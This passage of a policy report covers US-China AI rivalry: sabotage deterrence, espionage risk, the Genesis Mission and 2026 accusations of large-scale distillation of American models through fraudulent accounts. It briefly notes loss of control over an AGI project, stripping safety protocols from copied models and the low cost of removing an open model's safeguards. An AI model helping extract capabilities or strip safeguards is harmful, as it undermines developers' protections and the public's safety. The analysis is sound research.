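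Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argued that the United States couldn't hide a project to build AI far beyond human ability because the data centers would be too large and use too much power. A rival that believed the project would give America lasting dominance would have strong reasons to spy on it and, if it seemed close to success, to sabotage it. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers.

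The three expected this threat to work like nuclear deterrence, with each side holding back from a bid for dominance for fear that the other would wreck it. Some foreign spying helps keep the peace in such a system, since a country that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. The FBI, by contrast, treats Chinese spying on American companies purely as a threat. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a rival could learn how far a project had gotten without stealing the weights. But a spy with enough access to judge a project's progress might also be able to copy its files.

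One reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is that private labs are already building huge data centers visible to satellites, and canceling a government project wouldn't hide those sites or persuade China that they were harmless. A rival would also struggle to know when to strike, because a big advance can come from a new training method that no satellite would detect. These replies weaken the prediction of sabotage more than the prediction of espionage, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to recruit an insider when progress is hard to see from outside. A publicly announced race would add to that incentive, so strong security would need to be in place before the project began.

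The project could also move so fast that its builders lost control of what they had made. When Axios asked about this danger, Kuiken replied that he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged the risks and said the country would have to confront them. His answer explains why he would rather the United States have AGI than China, but it doesn't address the possibility that neither could control it. The Commission's recommendation did not require models to pass safety tests before work continued.

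### Congress, the Genesis Mission and the later reports

In early 2025, Congress was busy with a large budget bill, and the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and officials. Congress did not create the project in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, though the act would have been a natural place for it. The act instead required the Defense Department to set up a committee to study how AI might develop toward AGI and how the military should prepare.

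On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching a different project, the Genesis Mission, and likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Researchers would use it to work faster on problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one such problem.

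The Genesis Mission is an effort to use AI in science, while the Commission wanted a program to create AGI. Trump's order also relied on whatever money Congress had made available and didn't give AI suppliers a DX rating. It did require the Energy Department to vet users and set cybersecurity standards for outside partners, who also had to follow rules on classified information and exports. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The security rules protect what these companies share through the platform but don't cover the labs' own servers.

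The Commission turned to other priorities in its next report, published in November 2025 with 28 recommendations. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes a call for a large national effort on quantum technology, again to stay ahead of China. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to combine the offices that handle export controls and sanctions, now spread across several departments, into a single body. That would help the government catch companies that smuggle chips to China, but it would do little about spies inside AI labs.

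By the time the Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, 2026, Schriver had become chair and Kuiken vice chair. One chapter covers China's bid to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". The Commission had previously described a close contest in chips, but *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that it now found a "substantial" gap in computing power between the two countries, "largely due to U.S. export controls". Chinese companies had partly made up for the gap by using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that China's military wanted the chips for AI-enabled weapons.

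This finding weakens the case for a crash program, since it suggests that limiting China's access to chips has already protected much of America's lead. The limits also give China more reason to steal a finished model, because it would then not need the chips to train its own.

Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes new AI proposals from the Commission's 30 recommendations of 2026. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. The summary mentions neither an AGI project nor the security of American labs, but it covers only some of the recommendations, so it is weak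 evidence that the Commission has dropped the AGI project or ignored lab security.

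## The 2026 accusations that Chinese firms copy American models through their outputs

American labs and officials accuse several Chinese companies that publish open-weight models of training them on the answers of Claude, ChatGPT and other American systems, without permission and on a large scale. Copying answers doesn't require a break-in, so hunting for spies does little to stop it. This is nonetheless the most detailed accusation the US government has made publicly against named Chinese AI companies.

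### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student has usually already learned to write from a huge amount of text. Engineers collect questions in an area where they want it to improve, such as programming, and send them to the teacher. They throw out bad answers, which they can often detect automatically by running the code or checking the final number. Then they train the student on the remaining questions and answers. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's choice more likely. After enough examples, the student can solve new problems of the same kind.

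A teacher model that writes out its reasoning is especially useful, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the answer. Engineers can also have the teacher score the student's own attempts, and train the student to score higher.

A company that copies a teacher model through its outputs gets only a sample of the model's behavior. It doesn't get the weights, code or training data, or data center designs like those Linwei Ding took from Google. The student model trained on that sample may do badly on questions unlike those in it, and learns the teacher's caution about dangerous requests only if the sample includes examples of it. The company still needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it.

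### From the labs' complaints to a White House memo

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to the House Select Committee on China. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at the committee's April 16 hearing, cited the memo to argue that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods. Just Security reports that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek staff wrote programs that automatically queried American models and collected the answers for training.

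The same month, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check its records, and it competes with all three companies.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the complaint a government position in an April 23 memo. He accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. He conceded that the copies don't match the full performance of the originals, but worried that they could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and so take customers from American companies. He added that the copiers could "deliberately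 strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Under Kratsios's plan, the government would tell AI companies what it knew about the campaigns, help them coordinate their defenses, and work with them on best practices. It committed only to exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, though this was the one measure that could penalize a Chinese company beyond ending its access to American models. Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs. The administration also had a reason for restraint, because Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out.

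According to TechRadar, the State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the accusation with their foreign counterparts. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Kratsios later accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. He appears to have made the accusation in July, although CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. The accusation was more specific than the April memo, which had described a general practice.

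### The September advisory

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and wrote that these had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. A token is a word or part of a word. According to the agencies, the companies disguised their identities and spread out their requests so that no single provider would see the whole operation.

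| Company | Period | American models | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning and writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3, including coding and math |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Better coding and customer service in its Qwen models |
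| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding skills for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Billions of tokens of output |

The agencies wanted labs to detect suspicious use, share intelligence with cloud companies and other providers, and "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers so that the answers would be less useful for training. A lab that wrongly suspected an ordinary paying customer would give them worse answers without telling them.

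The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the standard vocabulary of American intelligence, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, well below the "almost certainly" that Biden's 2024 memorandum used about foreign states' aims. Awareness is also a weaker charge than direction. According to CyberScoop, the government's view is that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it.

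### How much the advisory proves

The agencies give far more detail than Kratsios did, including periods, models and the skills each company wanted. But the two longest passages, on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, don't include account records or sample exchanges, or explain how investigators connected the requests to the companies. The agencies may have good reasons for withholding these details, since publishing them would help the copiers hide, but readers have to take the attribution on trust. The figures for scale also add little to what was already public, because Anthropic's 16 million exchanges alone would amount to billions of tokens.

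The agencies' timeline conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the dates of the alleged campaign would still be wrong.

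The list for Moonshot AI has 18 entries. One is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a license that lets anyone build on them. Another, "Nano Banana", is the popular name of a Google image model that also seems to appear under its official name. These slips suggest that whoever compiled the lists did little checking. They don't refute the accusation, but a company that wanted to contest the advisory would start with them.

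The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is a poor guide to how much distillation matters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of American output would be less than 0.1% of that. Yet a small amount of good data late in training can make a big difference. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model, to make much smaller models better at reasoning. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could have helped it noticeably, but they are hardly enough to make a leading model.

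Moonshot AI's expectations also count against the claim that Chinese firms rely mainly on copying American models. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that relied mainly on copied answers would suffer less from that loss. Distillation probably saves these companies time and money on particular skills, while they do much of the work themselves.

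The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data gained by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the advisory, since the figure had convinced investors that a leading model could be built cheaply. CyberScoop had noted earlier that the figure covered only a final training run and left out the larger costs that came before it.

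The agencies don't estimate what the extra data cost, and the direct expense may have been small. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4's output, so a billion tokens would have cost $15,000. DeepSeek would mainly have avoided the cost of the research that made the answers good, which American labs had paid for. Whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything, the $5.6 million figure is a bad guide to what it costs to build such a model from scratch.

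### The House report of November 2026

Congress focused on the American companies that use Chinese models. In April 2026, two House committees opened an inquiry into the security risks of those models, amid concern about unauthorized distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committees published their findings on November 20 in *Beijing's AI Playbook*.

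The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China conclude in their third finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They add that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The committees received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but they also relied on the September advisory, so their finding only partly counts as independent confirmation of it. A classified annex may contain more information.

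The committees made 12 recommendations. One group, about five pages long, covers sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. Another, about one page long, covers penalizing illicit extraction. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the others, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

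Chinese models have become attractive to American companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where one helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees presented the companies as examples of a wider risk and didn't accuse them of breaking the law. If the models do contain abilities copied from American ones, American businesses are among those who benefit from the low price.

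The committees also warned that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete tools for breaking into computers. They put its ability close to that of an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Chinese model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. The warning doesn't establish whether Zhipu copied this ability or developed it alone, but the ability would matter either way.

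### Few penalties so far

The obvious punishment would be to add the accused firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Americans need a license to export controlled technology to a company on that list, and the department often refuses. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, reports that the government came close to adding DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, also over military ties.

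*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the department hadn't listed any company over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice. A listing would make it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it wouldn't close accounts the company had opened under false names. Anthropic's own steps that month address the problem more directly. Zhou reports that Anthropic made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

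Other measures affect the accused companies without addressing distillation itself:

- The Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes Chairman John Moolenaar's praise for it.
- A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
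- The administration was considering in November whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. That would discourage customers without a new restriction that might anger Beijing.

H.R. 8283, a House bill from Representative Bill Huizenga, would punish foreign entities that extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Diplomacy has been more conciliatory. The two House chairmen released their report hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

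### Whether it is espionage

People who call this spying point first to the thousands of accounts under false identities. These suggest that the buyers knew the labs would refuse them, since the labs restrict access from China and forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. The scale is also far larger than a researcher's curiosity would explain, and the agencies believe that Beijing probably knew.

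Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that some researchers working on distillation without the developer's consent have ties to the People's Liberation Army and the defense industry. Others are developing distilled models for surveillance and cyber operations. These papers show that parts of the Chinese state want the technique, but they don't show that the six companies worked for the state.

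China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless on September 9 and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including Americans, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. Although this defense doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts, the spokesperson has a point about the technique. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularized it in 2015, labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and CISA's announcement of the advisory, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, defines it in neutral terms.

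The six companies have made few public replies. In September 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its R1 paper in the journal *Nature*. It denied deliberately training the model underlying R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on web pages would find some copying of this kind hard to avoid.

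The labs' own conduct weakens their moral case. Authors, artists and news organizations have sued them for training on copyrighted work without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case over pirated books. The labs can answer that some courts have accepted training on lawfully obtained books as fair use, and that they didn't use false identities to get the books, but neither answer will satisfy writers whose books came from pirate sites.

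Trade secret law gives both sides arguments. A trade secret has to be secret, and a lab sends its model's answers to any account holder. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the outputs, though they forbid using them to build competing models. For civil suits, Congress also excluded reverse engineering from its definition of improper ways to acquire a secret. But the criminal law covers secrets obtained by "fraud, artifice, or deception". In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that harvesting millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A lab could make a similar argument about millions of answers, and a stronger one about model reasoning it had tried to hide.

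A charge of economic espionage, like those the judge threw out in Ding's case, would be harder still to prove. It depends on whether the companies intended to benefit Beijing or knew they would, while the agencies' judgment is about what Beijing knew of the companies. The desire to sell better models is enough to explain everything in the advisory. Fraud and breach of contract therefore describe the alleged conduct better than espionage. They also suggest a more practical response, in which labs check who their customers are and the government tells labs what it knows about customers using false identities.
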